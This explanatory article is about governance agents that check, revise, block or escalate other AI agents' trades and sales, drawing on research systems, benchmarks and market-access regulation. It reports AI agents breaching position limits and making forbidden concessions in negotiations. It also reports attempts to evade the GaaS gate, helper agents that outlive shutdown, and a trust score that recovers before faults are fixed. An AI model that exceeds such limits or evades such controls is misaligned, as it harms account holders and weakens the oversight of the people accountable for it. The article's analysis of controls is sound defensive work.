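# Governance agents that enforce rules on other agents in trading and decision systems

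## What a governance agent is and where it sits in a trading system

A governance agent is a part of an automated system that decides whether other agents' actions may take effect. In a trading system, those agents are programs that study markets and propose trades. The governance agent checks each proposal against a set of rules and can allow it, change it, block it or refer it to a person. It may be fixed code, a language model that judges the proposal, or both. Vendors also sell such components as "guardian agents", a term IT Brew credits to the research company Gartner.

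Financial firms have long traded with programs that follow formulas. Many newer trading programs run on language models. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. An agent connects the model to tools, which are functions the model can call to fetch information or take an action, and feeds each result back to the model before the next step. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a paper on trading with agents, describes them as reasoning over observations and acting through tools.

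*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses this loop, gave agents running on five language models practice accounts of $10,000 each and let them trade at live market prices from 13 April to 13 May. Every four hours, an agent began a new round in which it could request prices, check its account, search the news, run calculations and call a function to buy or sell. The agent could change the account only through that function, so a model without access to it could recommend a purchase but not make one.

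### One trade, from idea to exchange

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. For example, analyst agents read company reports, news and price histories and write summaries. A trading agent reads the summaries and proposes buying 500 shares of a company for a customer's account. A risk or compliance agent then checks the proposal against the account's rules. If the proposal follows the rules, the order goes to a broker, the firm that keeps the customer's account. The broker sends the order to an exchange, where it can be matched with other traders' orders.

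A trader can place a limit order, which sets the worst price they will accept, or a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available. The exchange keeps waiting limit orders in an order book, which lists offers to buy and offers to sell separately, each sorted by price. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices.

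If the cheapest offers in the book are 300 shares at $50.10 and 400 at $50.20, a market order for 500 shares takes all of the first offer and half of the second, and costs $25,070. The account now has a position in the company. A position is the amount of an asset that an account holds or, if it has sold borrowed shares, owes.

The proposed order would take the holding to 25 per cent of the account. If a rule capped any single holding at 15 per cent, a governance agent could refuse the order, cut it to 299 shares (just under $15,000), or refer it to a human. It can do these things only while the order is still inside the system. Once the exchange has matched the order with a counterparty, the trade can be reversed only by a second trade at whatever price the market then offers.

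### The power to stop an action

A governance agent is a component that other agents' actions must pass through before they take effect, and that has the authority to refuse them. Many components in trading systems have names that suggest they meet both conditions, but they meet only one or neither.

An adviser gives an opinion on a trade, and the trader may ignore it. Agents with titles such as "risk manager" or "critic" are often advisers. A supervisor assigns work by choosing which analyst to ask and deciding when it has heard enough. It may also be able to stop trades, but assigning tasks does not give it that ability. A detector examines actions that have already taken effect and can only raise an alert. A developer can find out which of these a component is by having it object to an order and checking whether the order still goes through.

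*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system organised like a trading firm, with a team of agents devoted to risk. The system ran on models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. Four analyst agents cover company accounts, public sentiment, news and price patterns. Two researchers then argue for and against an investment over several rounds, and a facilitator picks the view that prevailed. A trader agent decides what to buy or sell and how much. The risk team then debates that decision from risk-seeking, neutral and cautious standpoints.

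By the test above, the team is an adviser, because it can only give the trader feedback and suggest adjustments, even though it is described as the team that "controls" the firm's exposure. The power belongs to the next agent, the fund manager, which reads the risk debate, decides which adjustments to make, changes the trader's decision, and approves and executes the trade.

The fund manager is a governance agent if every order must wait for its approval. It is then a gate, meaning a check that comes before an action and can prevent it. But Xiao and colleagues also list placing orders in the market among the trader's own tasks, and if the trader can send an order by itself, the fund manager's approval is a formality. Which of these is true depends on how the system connects to the broker, which the chart of roles doesn't show.

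The experiment is of little help on this point. It was a backtest, a run of the strategy on past prices, from 1 January to 29 March 2024. The system gained at least 23.21 per cent on each of three stocks (Apple, Alphabet and Amazon). Its largest drawdown, the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far, was between 0.91 and 2.11 per cent. Xiao and colleagues credit the debates among the risk agents for the small drawdowns. But they compared the system only with buying and holding and with four simple trading rules, all of which differ from TradingAgents in almost every respect, so the risk team's contribution cannot be separated from that of the rest of the system. On each stock, at least one of the simple rules had a smaller drawdown. The four performance measures all describe the account and do not include how often the fund manager changed or refused a trade.

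Three months is also a short trial. Xiao and colleagues chose that length because each prediction took 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls. They note that the returns were implausibly smooth and attribute this to a period with few setbacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that some studies of language models in finance picked short test periods in rising markets, though it does not single out TradingAgents.

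### A critic that could not veto

LiveMACE, the benchmark with the practice accounts, recorded every step of its agents' decisions, so we can see how an adviser works. In its multi-agent version, a manager agent consults up to five specialists and writes a trading plan, which a separate execution agent carries out. Zhao and colleagues gave each role only the tools for its own job. Only the execution agent can trade. The critic, which challenges the plan before it is carried out, has no tools.

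The manager doesn't have to call the critic. When GPT-5.4 ran the system, the manager hardly ever consulted any agent except the market-price specialist, though the measure used excludes requests for calculations. When the manager does call the critic, the reply includes a field for "veto conditions", but nothing in the system enforces them. The manager reads them along with the other replies and decides, and the execution agent has instructions to carry out every item of the plan in order.

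The advice sometimes worked. On 14 April, in the system that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the market specialist proposed enlarging a bitcoin position to 45 per cent of the balance. The position already used twofold leverage, meaning that borrowed money doubled its exposure. The critic named the portfolio's 68 per cent exposure to leveraged cryptocurrency as the main risk and recommended cutting the holding of ether, another cryptocurrency. A second specialist argued against the bitcoin purchase. The manager's final plan left the bitcoin position unchanged and halved the ether holding.

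On 11 May, the plan in the system that ran on Qwen3-Max was to buy the cryptocurrencies ether and solana at twofold leverage. The critic proposed leverage of 1.5 and half the intended size. The manager asked the market specialist for a second look, then opened both positions at twofold leverage, with 22 and 14 per cent of the balance. Over the next 24 hours, ether fell by about 1.5 per cent. The account lost 0.08 per cent, while a matched account with a single agent gained 0.64 per cent.

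The critic was an adviser because the order went through despite its objection. That classification would be the same if ether had risen, and one losing day does not prove the critic right. The critic was also an adviser on 14 April, when the manager happened to agree with it.

Zhao and colleagues scored collaboration by how many roles the manager consulted and how much of their evidence it cited. Both rounds got full marks, so a high score doesn't show whether a warning constrained anyone. For all four models with usable results, the largest drawdown was 0.25 to 2.85 percentage points greater in the multi-agent version, which had a critic, than in the single-agent version. The two versions differ in much more than the critic, so this comparison doesn't measure the critic's effect, but it doesn't support the idea that adding a critic is enough to reduce risk.

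The manager is a supervisor. It can hold back a trade because the execution agent acts only on its plan, but it can hold back only its own trades, and no other role can refuse the manager. The execution agent is in the right place for a governance agent, directly before the trade, but has no authority to refuse it. Combining it with the critic, which has something like that authority, on a form, but acts elsewhere in the process, would make a governance agent. The team as built does not have one.

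Another version of LiveMACE contains a detector. A single agent received written rules, including a limit of 15 per cent of the account on any one asset, and a fixed program scored its trades afterwards. On 5 May GPT-5.4, acting as the agent, reasoned that solana made up about 13.66 per cent of its account and that buying another $600 would keep it under the limit. This was a simple addition error, since $600 was about 6 per cent of the roughly $10,000 account, and the program recorded a holding of 19.44 per cent. Two hours later the agent placed another order, for $900, and the holding reached 28.04 per cent. The program could identify the breach after the first order but could not prevent the second order.

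Over the month, the share of rounds that satisfied every mandatory rule ranged from 61 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 89 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A round could fail without a forbidden purchase if a rise in price pushed a holding over its limit.

### Agents in real accounts

These experiments did not risk customers' money. But during 2026, several retail brokers opened real accounts to agents. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times reports that Moomoo did so in April, and also names Webull. Robinhood followed in May. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes how its customers could link an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other services. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange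 Coinbase offer similar connections.

At the end of September, Robinhood went further and began offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By the company's own count, more than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts under the earlier arrangement (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform, or about 200 per account, so the figure probably includes requests for information as well as trades.

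Nobody has yet measured how much of the market trading by agents accounts for. The figure in circulation is a company's forecast about its own business. Neil McDonald, Moomoo's chief executive in the United States, estimates that agents could execute about 20 per cent of the firm's trading volume by the end of the year.

Some customers run small teams of agents. The same article describes an investor with three Claude agents: one looks for promising stocks, one checks open positions before the market closes, and one writes a weekly report. The position checker resembles a compliance officer, but it would be a governance agent only if the other agents' orders needed its approval to reach the broker.

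Robinhood customers can cap how much an agent may trade at a time and require it to ask for approval before each transaction. Both controls are gates because they can stop an order. Code enforces the cap, while a person gives the approval. The notification that Robinhood sends after every trade is a detector. Disconnecting the agent prevents later orders but leaves earlier ones in place. Approval is optional, and a customer who wants an agent to trade overnight has a reason to leave it off. The remaining limits are then the cap and the separate account.

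The same arrangement appears outside trading, where an agent can propose to spend money and something it does not control can decline the payment. Robinhood also lets agents shop with a virtual credit card, for example to book flights or restaurant tables. The Decoder reports that spending limits apply and that the agent never receives the real card number. Entrepreneur's *Robinhood Will Now Let AI Trade Your Stocks* adds that customers can require approval for every purchase.

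## How one agent can constrain another

When a card system declines a shopping agent's payment, the payment fails even if the agent disagrees with the spending limit or has made a mistake in its reasoning. Developers can give a governance agent the same control over trading agents if they meet four conditions. If they miss one, the governance agent may only be able to advise the trading agents.

### Four conditions for enforcement

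Every action that can change the account has to pass through the governance agent. This includes changes to pending orders and transfers of cash, which can do as much harm as new purchases.

The governance agent must also be the only component with credentials to place orders, meaning the keys or passwords that the broker accepts as proof of who is sending an order. A broker cannot tell a checked order from an unchecked one if both arrive with a valid key. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and permissions. Agents should not use shared credentials or those of the person they act for.

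The governed agents must not be able to edit the rules or the records that the rules rely on. A cap of 15 per cent of the account does not constrain an agent that can raise it to 30 per cent. A rule can also fail because a record is wrong, even if nobody has changed the rule. For example, a gate that relied on GPT-5.4's mistaken total for its solana holding in LiveMACE would have let the purchase through. The governance agent therefore has to read holdings and prices from the broker or another source outside the trading agent's control.

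Finally, if the governance agent crashes or loses its price feed, the system must stop taking on new risk. If orders go straight to the broker during an outage, nothing enforces the rules, and a checking program is most likely to fall behind when trading is heaviest. Refusing every order isn't safe either, because an account with a falling position may need to sell. A sensible default is to refuse orders that would open or enlarge a position, but let a person or a simple fixed program reduce existing positions.

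Computer scientists worked out much of how one agent can constrain another long before language models could trade. Minsky and Ungureanu's *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000) addresses networks of programs that were written by different organisations and had little reason to trust each other to follow a rule. It gives every agent a controller, a separate program that handles the agent's messages. All the controllers carry the same set of rules, called the law.

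To send a message, an agent hands it to its controller. The controller applies the law to the message and to its record of the agent, which holds details such as the agent's role or remaining budget. It can then forward, alter or drop the message, and update the record. The recipient's controller applies the law again when the message arrives. Agents cannot access the records directly.

The scheme works if every message goes through correctly working controllers that apply the same law. To confirm that the laws match, the sender's controller attaches a short fingerprint computed from the law's text, and the recipient's controller accepts the message only if the fingerprint matches its own. This is enough to protect against bugs and ignorance, which were Minsky and Ungureanu's main concern. They add that protecting against deliberate cheating also requires certifying the controllers and the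 machines they run on, and having the controllers digitally sign their messages.

Agents don't have to take part, but if a database answers only queries sent under the law, any agent that wants its data must obey the law. Similarly, if a broker connection accepts orders only from the governance agent, any trading agent that wants to use the connection must follow the governance agent's rules.

Minsky and Ungureanu prefer many controllers to one central coordinator, which they describe as a bottleneck and "a dangerous single point of failure". Their design suits rules that a controller can apply using only one agent's record. A cap on the combined holdings of ten trading agents is harder to enforce, because no single agent's record contains the total. A firm could divide the cap into ten smaller ones, but an agent with nothing to buy would leave its share unused. Otherwise something has to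 keep a shared count, which reintroduces a single point of failure.

Minsky (2014) later proposed, in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, a framework that controls messages between components without relying on knowledge of their code. This is useful for language models because a gate only has to read the orders a model proposes, which nobody can reliably predict by examining the model's internals.

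### Passing on permissions

Some agents can create other agents and give them part of a job. The new agents need permissions, and the safe rule is that an agent can pass on only some of its own permissions.

In the main example in *Law-Governed Interaction*, a regulator gives each agent a budget of database queries, and the agent's controller deducts one for every query the agent sends. An agent with 100 queries can give 30 to another agent, but its controller first reduces its own budget to 70. Sharing budgets therefore cannot increase the total that the regulator issued.

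Suppose a trading agent may buy up to $10,000 of shares a day and creates two helpers. If each helper gets a copy of the permission, the three agents can spend $30,000 a day in total. Under the budget rule, the agent might give one helper $4,000 and the other $3,000, which leaves $3,000 for itself.

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each step of delegation, so that a helper gets only the permissions its task requires. Narrowing is not enough for limits on amounts. Two helpers with permission to spend $6,000 each have less authority than their parent, but together they can spend $12,000, which may exceed the parent's limit. The parent therefore has to divide its limit among its helpers. A ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares) needs no division, since every helper can inherit it.

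An agent can also get around a missing permission by asking another agent that has it to act. Security engineers call the agent that complies a "confused deputy". Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They propose checking authority again at every sensitive action, against the person or organisation the agents work for. A request from another agent does not count as proof. If a research agent without trading rights asks an execution agent to buy shares, the governance agent should treat the order as coming from the research agent and refuse it.

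Permissions can change while a long task is running. If a firm checks an agent's permissions at 9 a.m. and then at noon withdraws its right to trade, the earlier check is out of date, and the withdrawal has to interrupt the agent and any helper agents it created. Reid and colleagues also describe helpers that keep running after someone shuts down the agent that created them. They suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down all its helpers, that each helper should have a time limit, and that the platform should cap how many can run at once.

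### Preventing a breach or penalising it

A rule can constrain an agent in two ways. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible. A sanction is a penalty after a violation, such as lower trust or suspension. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, treats the choice between them as a decision about a system's architecture. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (roughly, "where there is law, there is punishment"; 2007), Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum contrast regimentation with "enforcement". The four conditions above concern enforcement in a wider sense that includes prevention.

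Much of this work grew out of research on electronic institutions, software environments in which agents from different developers interact under explicit rules. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that runs such institutions, using as its example a double auction, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit offers. The agents never contact each other directly. Instead, each agent sends its messages to its own governor, a component that passes on only those the rules allow at that stage. For instance, after a round of bidding, the rules can restrict buyers to accepting the lowest offer. If a buyer tries to accept a higher one, the governor doesn't pass the message on.

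The approach is still in use. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, names electronic institutions among its foundations.

A filter can block an agent's forbidden actions but cannot make it perform required ones. Esteva and colleagues' system keeps a list of each agent's outstanding obligations. Minsky and Ungureanu go further in one version of their budget law, which requires an agent that receives queries but uses none for ten seconds to return its budget to the regulator. If the agent fails to do so, its controller returns the budget.

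A controller can sanction an agent that hasn't met an obligation by carrying out the obligation itself. Unlike a fine, this doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or on how it responds to penalties. In trading, for example, if an agent has to reduce a position by the end of the day and hasn't, a governance agent could place the sale.

Regimentation requires a rule that a program can apply before the action, using facts available at that moment, such as a cap on a holding. A ban on spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) is harder to enforce this way because a single order does not reveal the intent. Regimentation also blocks exceptions that a sensible person would allow. A firm that expects many justified exceptions may prefer to allow the action and ask for an explanation afterwards.

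### The verdicts

The earlier order for 500 shares would break the account's 15 per cent cap on a single holding, and each verdict affects that order differently.

If the governance agent allows an order, the order goes to the broker unchanged. If the agent issues a warning, the order still goes to the broker, and the trading agent or a supervisor gets a message about the breach. A warning can improve later decisions, but it doesn't reduce the holding that breaches the cap. A cap enforced only by warnings is a soft limit.

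Revising the order to 299 shares keeps some of the trade, but no agent proposed the resulting order. Revision is safest when an order doesn't depend on another one. A trading agent may want to buy shares in one oil company and sell borrowed shares in another, so that a fall in the oil price causes a loss on one side and a gain on the other. If the governance agent halves only the purchase, both orders may satisfy the rules but no longer balance each other.

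A block stops the order altogether. The trading agent may then propose something else or repeat the same order, so the system needs a rule about how often an agent may try again.

Escalation passes the decision to a person or a higher authority and holds the order until an answer comes. The price can move in the meantime, so the governance agent should check the order again after approval. It also needs a default for when nobody replies. People can review only a limited number of requests, and Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approvals become reflexive. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and automatically handling low-risk, reversible actions.

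### Governance-as-a-Service

In *Governance-as-a-Service*, Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary (2025) turned many of these ideas into software called GaaS and tested it on simulated trading. GaaS sits between the agents and the outside world. People write the rules in a file, and a fixed program rather than a language model checks each proposed action against them. GaaS needs neither the agents' cooperation nor access to their instructions or internal workings.

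The core of the design is an enforcement function that takes five inputs: the agent, the proposed action, the current situation, the active rules and the agent's past violations. It returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or escalate. The function first tests the action against every rule, recording 1 for a violation and 0 for none. It then picks the verdict based on the type of rule, the agent's record and a score called the trust factor.

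In coercive mode, GaaS blocks any action that violates a rule, whatever the agent's score. In normative mode, it issues a warning and lets the action go ahead. Adaptive mode applies to the rules that are not coercive and takes the agent's history into account. GaaS warns an agent with a high score after a first violation, but escalates if the agent repeats violations or has a low score. When an action breaks several rules, a block takes priority over escalation, and escalation over a warning. If the score falls below a critical level, GaaS may block everything the agent proposes or call in a person.

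The trading agents had five rules:

- No position may exceed 5 per cent of the account's net value (coercive).
- The account may not buy with less than $500 in cash (coercive).
- The account may not sell short (coercive).
- An agent may make at most 50 trades a day in one asset (normative).
- An agent may not buy when the relative strength index is above 80, or sell when it is below 20 (mimetic).

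The relative strength index is a number from 0 to 100 that compares an asset's recent gains with its recent losses. Gaurav and colleagues call rules about following good practice "mimetic".

The GaaS paper's appendix contains a table of verdicts that conflicts with the main text. In the table, a high-scoring agent that breaks a coercive rule gets only a warning and a lower score. GaaS blocks the action only if the agent's score is medium or low. Under these verdicts, the 5 per cent cap is a hard limit only for agents with medium or low scores, which makes the score far more important than the main text suggests.

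### A score that harmless activity improves

The appendix defines the trust factor as 1 minus an average penalty. With the weights that it recommends for trading, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

Trust = 1 − (0.9 × coercive violations + 0.4 × normative violations + 0.2 × mimetic violations + 0.6 × severity sum) ÷ number of actions

Every rule has a severity between 0 and 1. An agent's severity sum is the total severity of its violations, with older violations given less weight.

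Suppose an agent has committed two coercive violations and has a severity sum of 1.5. Its total penalty is 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.7. After 10 actions, its trust is 1 − 2.7/10 = 0.73. If it then behaves harmlessly until it has taken 100 actions, its trust rises to 1 − 2.7/100 = 0.973, although the two violations are just as serious as before. This calculation holds the severity sum fixed, but in GaaS the sum shrinks over time, so the score would recover slightly further.

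Some recovery is reasonable, since an agent with two violations in 100 trades has a better record than one with two in 10. But an average responds weakly even to persistent violations. The score of an agent that broke one coercive rule in every tenth action would settle near 0.91. Gaurav and colleagues give 0.3 as an example of a score that might trigger escalation in high-risk uses, but an agent would have to break a coercive rule in more than three-quarters of its actions to settle that low. An agent that broke the limit of 50 trades a day with every action would settle near 0.6.

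Adaptive mode partly remedies this, because GaaS also counts how often an agent has broken each rule and can escalate when the count is high. Harmless trades do not reduce the count.

The formula in the main text instead adds up a weighted compliance rate for each type of rule and subtracts the weighted severity sum, without dividing that sum by the number of actions. With the same weights, the agent with two violations scores 0.42 after 10 actions and about 0.58 after 100, and the highest possible score is 1.5. The two formulas therefore differ in how quickly an agent regains trust and in what a perfect score is, so a firm that used a threshold from one with the other would get the wrong verdicts.

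### What the trading test showed

Gaurav and colleagues ran the test on historical share prices, with agents that used the language models DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Each day the agents proposed to buy, sell or hold. The first run had no governance, the second had GaaS, and the third had GaaS plus deliberately inserted trades that broke the rules.

In the second run, GaaS blocked 33 of 42 trades, all because the position would have been too large. In the third, it blocked 693 trades and allowed 7, with 5 warnings and 5 escalations. The average trust factor was 0.727 without governance, 0.673 with GaaS and 0.639 with the inserted faults.

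The blocking evidently worked, in that a fixed program stopped many orders that broke numerical rules. The trust factor is harder to interpret. The share of trades that GaaS blocked rose from 79 to 98 per cent between the second and third runs, yet average trust fell by only 0.034. Gaurav and colleagues regard this small change as a sign of fairness, but it could equally mean that the score barely distinguishes an ordinary agent from one that breaks rules on almost every trade.

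The scores also don't match the appendix formula. Under that formula, an agent with no violations would score 1, but the ungoverned agents averaged 0.727 with no recorded violations. If the actions in the formula are the 42 trades, the trust score after 33 coercive violations would be at most 0.29, below the reported 0.673.

The ungoverned run is also a poor comparison. Gaurav and colleagues counted its trades as fully compliant by definition, since no rules applied. They could have run the same checks without blocking anything, to measure how many forbidden trades the agents make when nothing stops them. The 33 blocks in the second run suggest that the number would have been high.

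The GaaS paper does not report wrongful blocks for trading. Its appendix gives GaaS a precision of 95 per cent, meaning that 5 per cent of its blocks stopped harmless actions, and a recall of 90 per cent, meaning that it missed a tenth of the harmful ones. But these figures combine trading with a separate experiment on essay writing, where enforcing a rule might mean judging whether an essay contains hate speech. Errors in that judgment have little to do with errors in checking whether a position exceeds 5 per cent. In trading, a block can also be correct under the rule and still costly. Only 9 trades got through in the second run, and all 33 blocked trades were of a kind that a governance agent could have reduced to a permitted size, but GaaS has no verdict for reducing a trade.

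The appendix also describes 300 attempts to get past GaaS. Depending on the type of attempt, 35 to 50 per cent succeeded at first, and 10 to 20 per cent still succeeded after Gaurav and colleagues improved the rules.

### Whether a falling score can deter an agent

Gaurav and colleagues write that the trust factor "actively incentivizes" safe behaviour. A penalty gives people an incentive because they want to keep their money, job or freedom. An agent has no such reason to avoid a lower score unless something gives it one. *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, a paper on rules for software agents, similarly criticises earlier research for not examining deeply enough why an agent ought to comply.

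Developers could give an agent a reason to keep its score high by including the score in its training reward. They could also show the agent its score and explain that it will lose the right to trade if the score is low. An agent that aims for profit over several months might then give up a forbidden trade today to stay in the market. To do this, the agent must know the rule, plan that far ahead and predict the penalty correctly. Gaurav and colleagues did not test any of this in the GaaS experiment, but they list structured feedback, from which agents could learn to adapt, as future work.

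The company that runs the agent may care about the score even if the agent doesn't. If a suspension costs the company money, it has a reason to repair or replace the agent. For this to work, the score has to be tied to whoever is responsible for the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a lasting identity linked to a named person who is accountable for it. Without that link, an owner could replace the agent, keep the same faulty instructions, and start again with a clean record.

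If a low score leads to more blocks, even an agent that does not try to keep its score high will lose power. This protects the account by removing the agent's ability to act, just as Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers take back an unused budget. The protection depends on the quality of the score. If the score is an average that recovers with every harmless action, an agent can regain power before anyone has repaired its fault. In the trading test, almost every verdict other than "allow" was a block, so the results provide very little evidence of what the score adds.

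### The Organizational Control Layer

In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) built a governance agent for online sales that can revise other agents' actions as well as block them. It acts as a gate for agents that negotiate prices, promise refunds or make payments. The gate separates the decision an agent proposes from the one the platform executes, and only the executed decision can change anything outside the system.

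The layer has four parts. A role policy sets what each agent may propose or authorise. A gate policy checks the proposal against the known constraints and returns a verdict of approve, revise, block or escalate. An escalation policy handles cases beyond the local agent's authority, and an audit policy records each proposal and its outcome.

The gate needs facts that are not in the proposal. An offer to sell for $85 is acceptable if the seller's lowest price is $80 but forbidden if it is $90, and a filter that checks only the wording of the offer cannot distinguish the two cases. Similarly, an order for 500 shares may be harmless in one trading account and break a limit in another.

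Shi and colleagues tested the layer on a seller agent that faced 50 difficult buyers, whose profiles they generated with a language model. Some buyers pressed for extremely low prices, some tried to obtain private payment details, and some wasted time. The seller opened at $180 and could not go below $90, the buyer could pay at most $120, and each negotiation lasted up to ten rounds.

With GPT-5.4 as the seller and no control layer, 94 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, but only 12 per cent ended in a deal without a violation. The seller took at least one forbidden action in 88 per cent of negotiations. With the layer, 96 per cent ended in a valid deal, and Shi and colleagues observed no forbidden actions. Negotiations also averaged 2.58 rounds instead of 5.36.

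A separate experiment compared six arrangements on the same 50 buyers, and so gives a better idea of which part of the layer produced the improvement:

| Arrangement | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Rules in the seller's instructions | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Check on the lowest price only | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| General check that can only block | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
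| Control layer without revision | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Telling the seller the rules did not help, but the difference between 94 and 98 per cent is only two negotiations, too few to show that the instructions made things worse. The price check prevented many violations, but not those that did not involve the lowest price. Broader checks stopped all the observed violations, even when they could only block. Revision raised the share of valid deals from 60 to 94 per cent because the seller no longer had to find an acceptable offer by itself.

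Shi and colleagues also compared their control layer with ToolGuard, a system that turns written policies into code that allows or blocks an action. Both prevented every observed violation. ToolGuard reached a valid deal in 60 per cent of negotiations and the control layer in all of them. But ToolGuard could give the seller only one further attempt after a block, and 34 of the 37 further attempts failed. The comparison mainly shows the value of a way to repair a rejected offer, so Shi and colleagues do not claim that ToolGuard is weaker in general.

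In the general design, escalation can send a case to a person, but in the test a fixed program handled it by replacing the forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one, for example by raising $85 to $90. This is revision by the definitions above. The 48 escalations in the main test therefore provide no evidence about how well or how quickly a human reviewer would have decided.

Offers in a price negotiation are also unusually easy to revise, because there is one number to change and one nearest permitted value. A trading order that breaks a limit may have several possible repairs, such as buying less, selling something else first or waiting, and these can affect the account very differently.

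With GPT-5.4, the seller's average reward fell from 26.95 to 18.39 when the control layer was added, though the experiment makes it hard to tell how much the seller really lost. Shi and colleagues calculate the reward as the amount by which the sale price exceeds the seller's lowest acceptable price, minus 0.10 for each round. A sale below that lowest price counts as zero rather than as a loss, which makes the seller without controls look better than it was. Shi and colleagues say the layer also removed gains the seller had made by breaking the rules.

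The results varied with the model. The reward fell from 22.71 to 18.24 with Gemini 3.1 but rose from 19.72 to 21.67 with Qwen 3.5. The layer intercepted a threat in 94 per cent of negotiations with GPT-5.4, 82 per cent with Gemini and 60 per cent with Qwen. A lower rate could mean that the seller proposed fewer forbidden actions, or that the checks detected fewer of them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that indirect wording may escape checks designed for explicit violations.

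They also found that the seller without controls did slightly better in markets where the buyer's highest price was close to the seller's lowest, or where the opening price was far above both. The rule that prevents bad concessions also limits the offers a cooperative seller can make while negotiating.

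## Limits on orders, positions and losses

Shi and colleagues' control layer enforced the seller's $90 minimum by comparing two numbers. Most trading limits work the same way. A program compares a figure from the proposed order or the account with a threshold that a person chose in advance. The comparison doesn't include the agent's reasons for trading, so a persuasive but wrong argument doesn't affect the result.

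### The common limits as tests

In the table, "equity" means the value of everything in the account minus what the account owes.

| Limit | The test passes if | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | Number of shares ≤ maximum | A mistyped or miscalculated quantity |
| Order value | Shares × price ≤ maximum | An order that commits too much money |
| Price collar | Order price is within a set percentage of the market price | Buying far above the market or selling far below it |
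| Message rate | Orders, changes and cancellations in the last second ≤ maximum | A program stuck in a loop |
| Position | Value of the holding after the order ÷ equity ≤ cap | Too much money in one asset |
| Leverage | Total value of positions ÷ equity ≤ maximum | Losses that borrowing has magnified |
| Daily loss | Equity at the start of the day − equity now ≤ maximum | A strategy that suddenly stops working |
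| Drawdown | 1 − current value ÷ peak value ≤ maximum | A gradual decline over many days |
| Permitted instruments | The asset is on an approved list | Trading in assets that nobody has assessed |

Firms usually need limits on both the size and the value of an order. An order for 10,000 shares costs $30,000 at $3 a share and $6 million at $600. A market order doesn't specify a price, so the program has to estimate its value from the current offers and leave a margin in case the price moves.

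A price collar needs a reference price, such as the lowest current offer. If that offer is $50 and the collar is 5 per cent, an agent may bid up to $52.50. But the agent's own purchases can push the reference price up, so each new order passes at a slightly higher price than the last. A second collar that uses the price from several minutes earlier can stop this.

If an account peaked at $10.4 million and is now worth $9.568 million, its drawdown is 1 − 9.568/10.4 = 8 per cent. A daily loss limit resets each morning and can miss a slow decline. An account that loses 1.5 per cent every day never breaches a daily limit of 2 per cent, but after ten days its drawdown is 14 per cent. The program also has to correct for deposits and withdrawals. If the customer pays in $832,000, the account is worth $10.4 million again, and an uncorrected formula gives a drawdown of zero.

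An account can breach some limits without placing an order. Suppose it has $10 million of equity, borrows another $10 million and holds $20 million of shares, so its leverage is 2. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, they are worth $18 million, equity drops to $8 million and leverage rises to 2.25. The program therefore has to repeat the account tests as prices change.

A failed test or a person's decision triggers a kill switch, which cancels open orders and stops new ones but does not close positions. An account that owns $1 million of shares when the switch is triggered still owns them afterwards.

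### What the law requires

Brokers in the United States must apply limits of this kind to the orders they send to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set this requirement in Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers' own orders and their customers' orders, including those that customers send directly through a broker's connection.

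The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders. They must also prevent orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. These limits apply to combined orders, so a broker can't comply by checking each order on its own.

The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer's agent cannot raise its own limit. The broker may use software from an independent supplier. According to SEC staff guidance summarised by the National Law Review, it may also hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a broker, if that customer is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. Each year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, explains in *Market Access Rule* that this certification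 is based on periodic tests of the controls.

The European Union's rules describe the controls in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before an order reaches a market, the firm must apply price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a limit on messages. It must also block a trader's orders in instruments the trader has no permission to trade. After a strategy has executed a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on.

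A firm may release an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the release, and a designated person has to authorise it.

RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. The European Securities and Markets Authority adds that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. RTS 6 requires the firm to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel only a faulty agent's orders. While the firm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds of an event.

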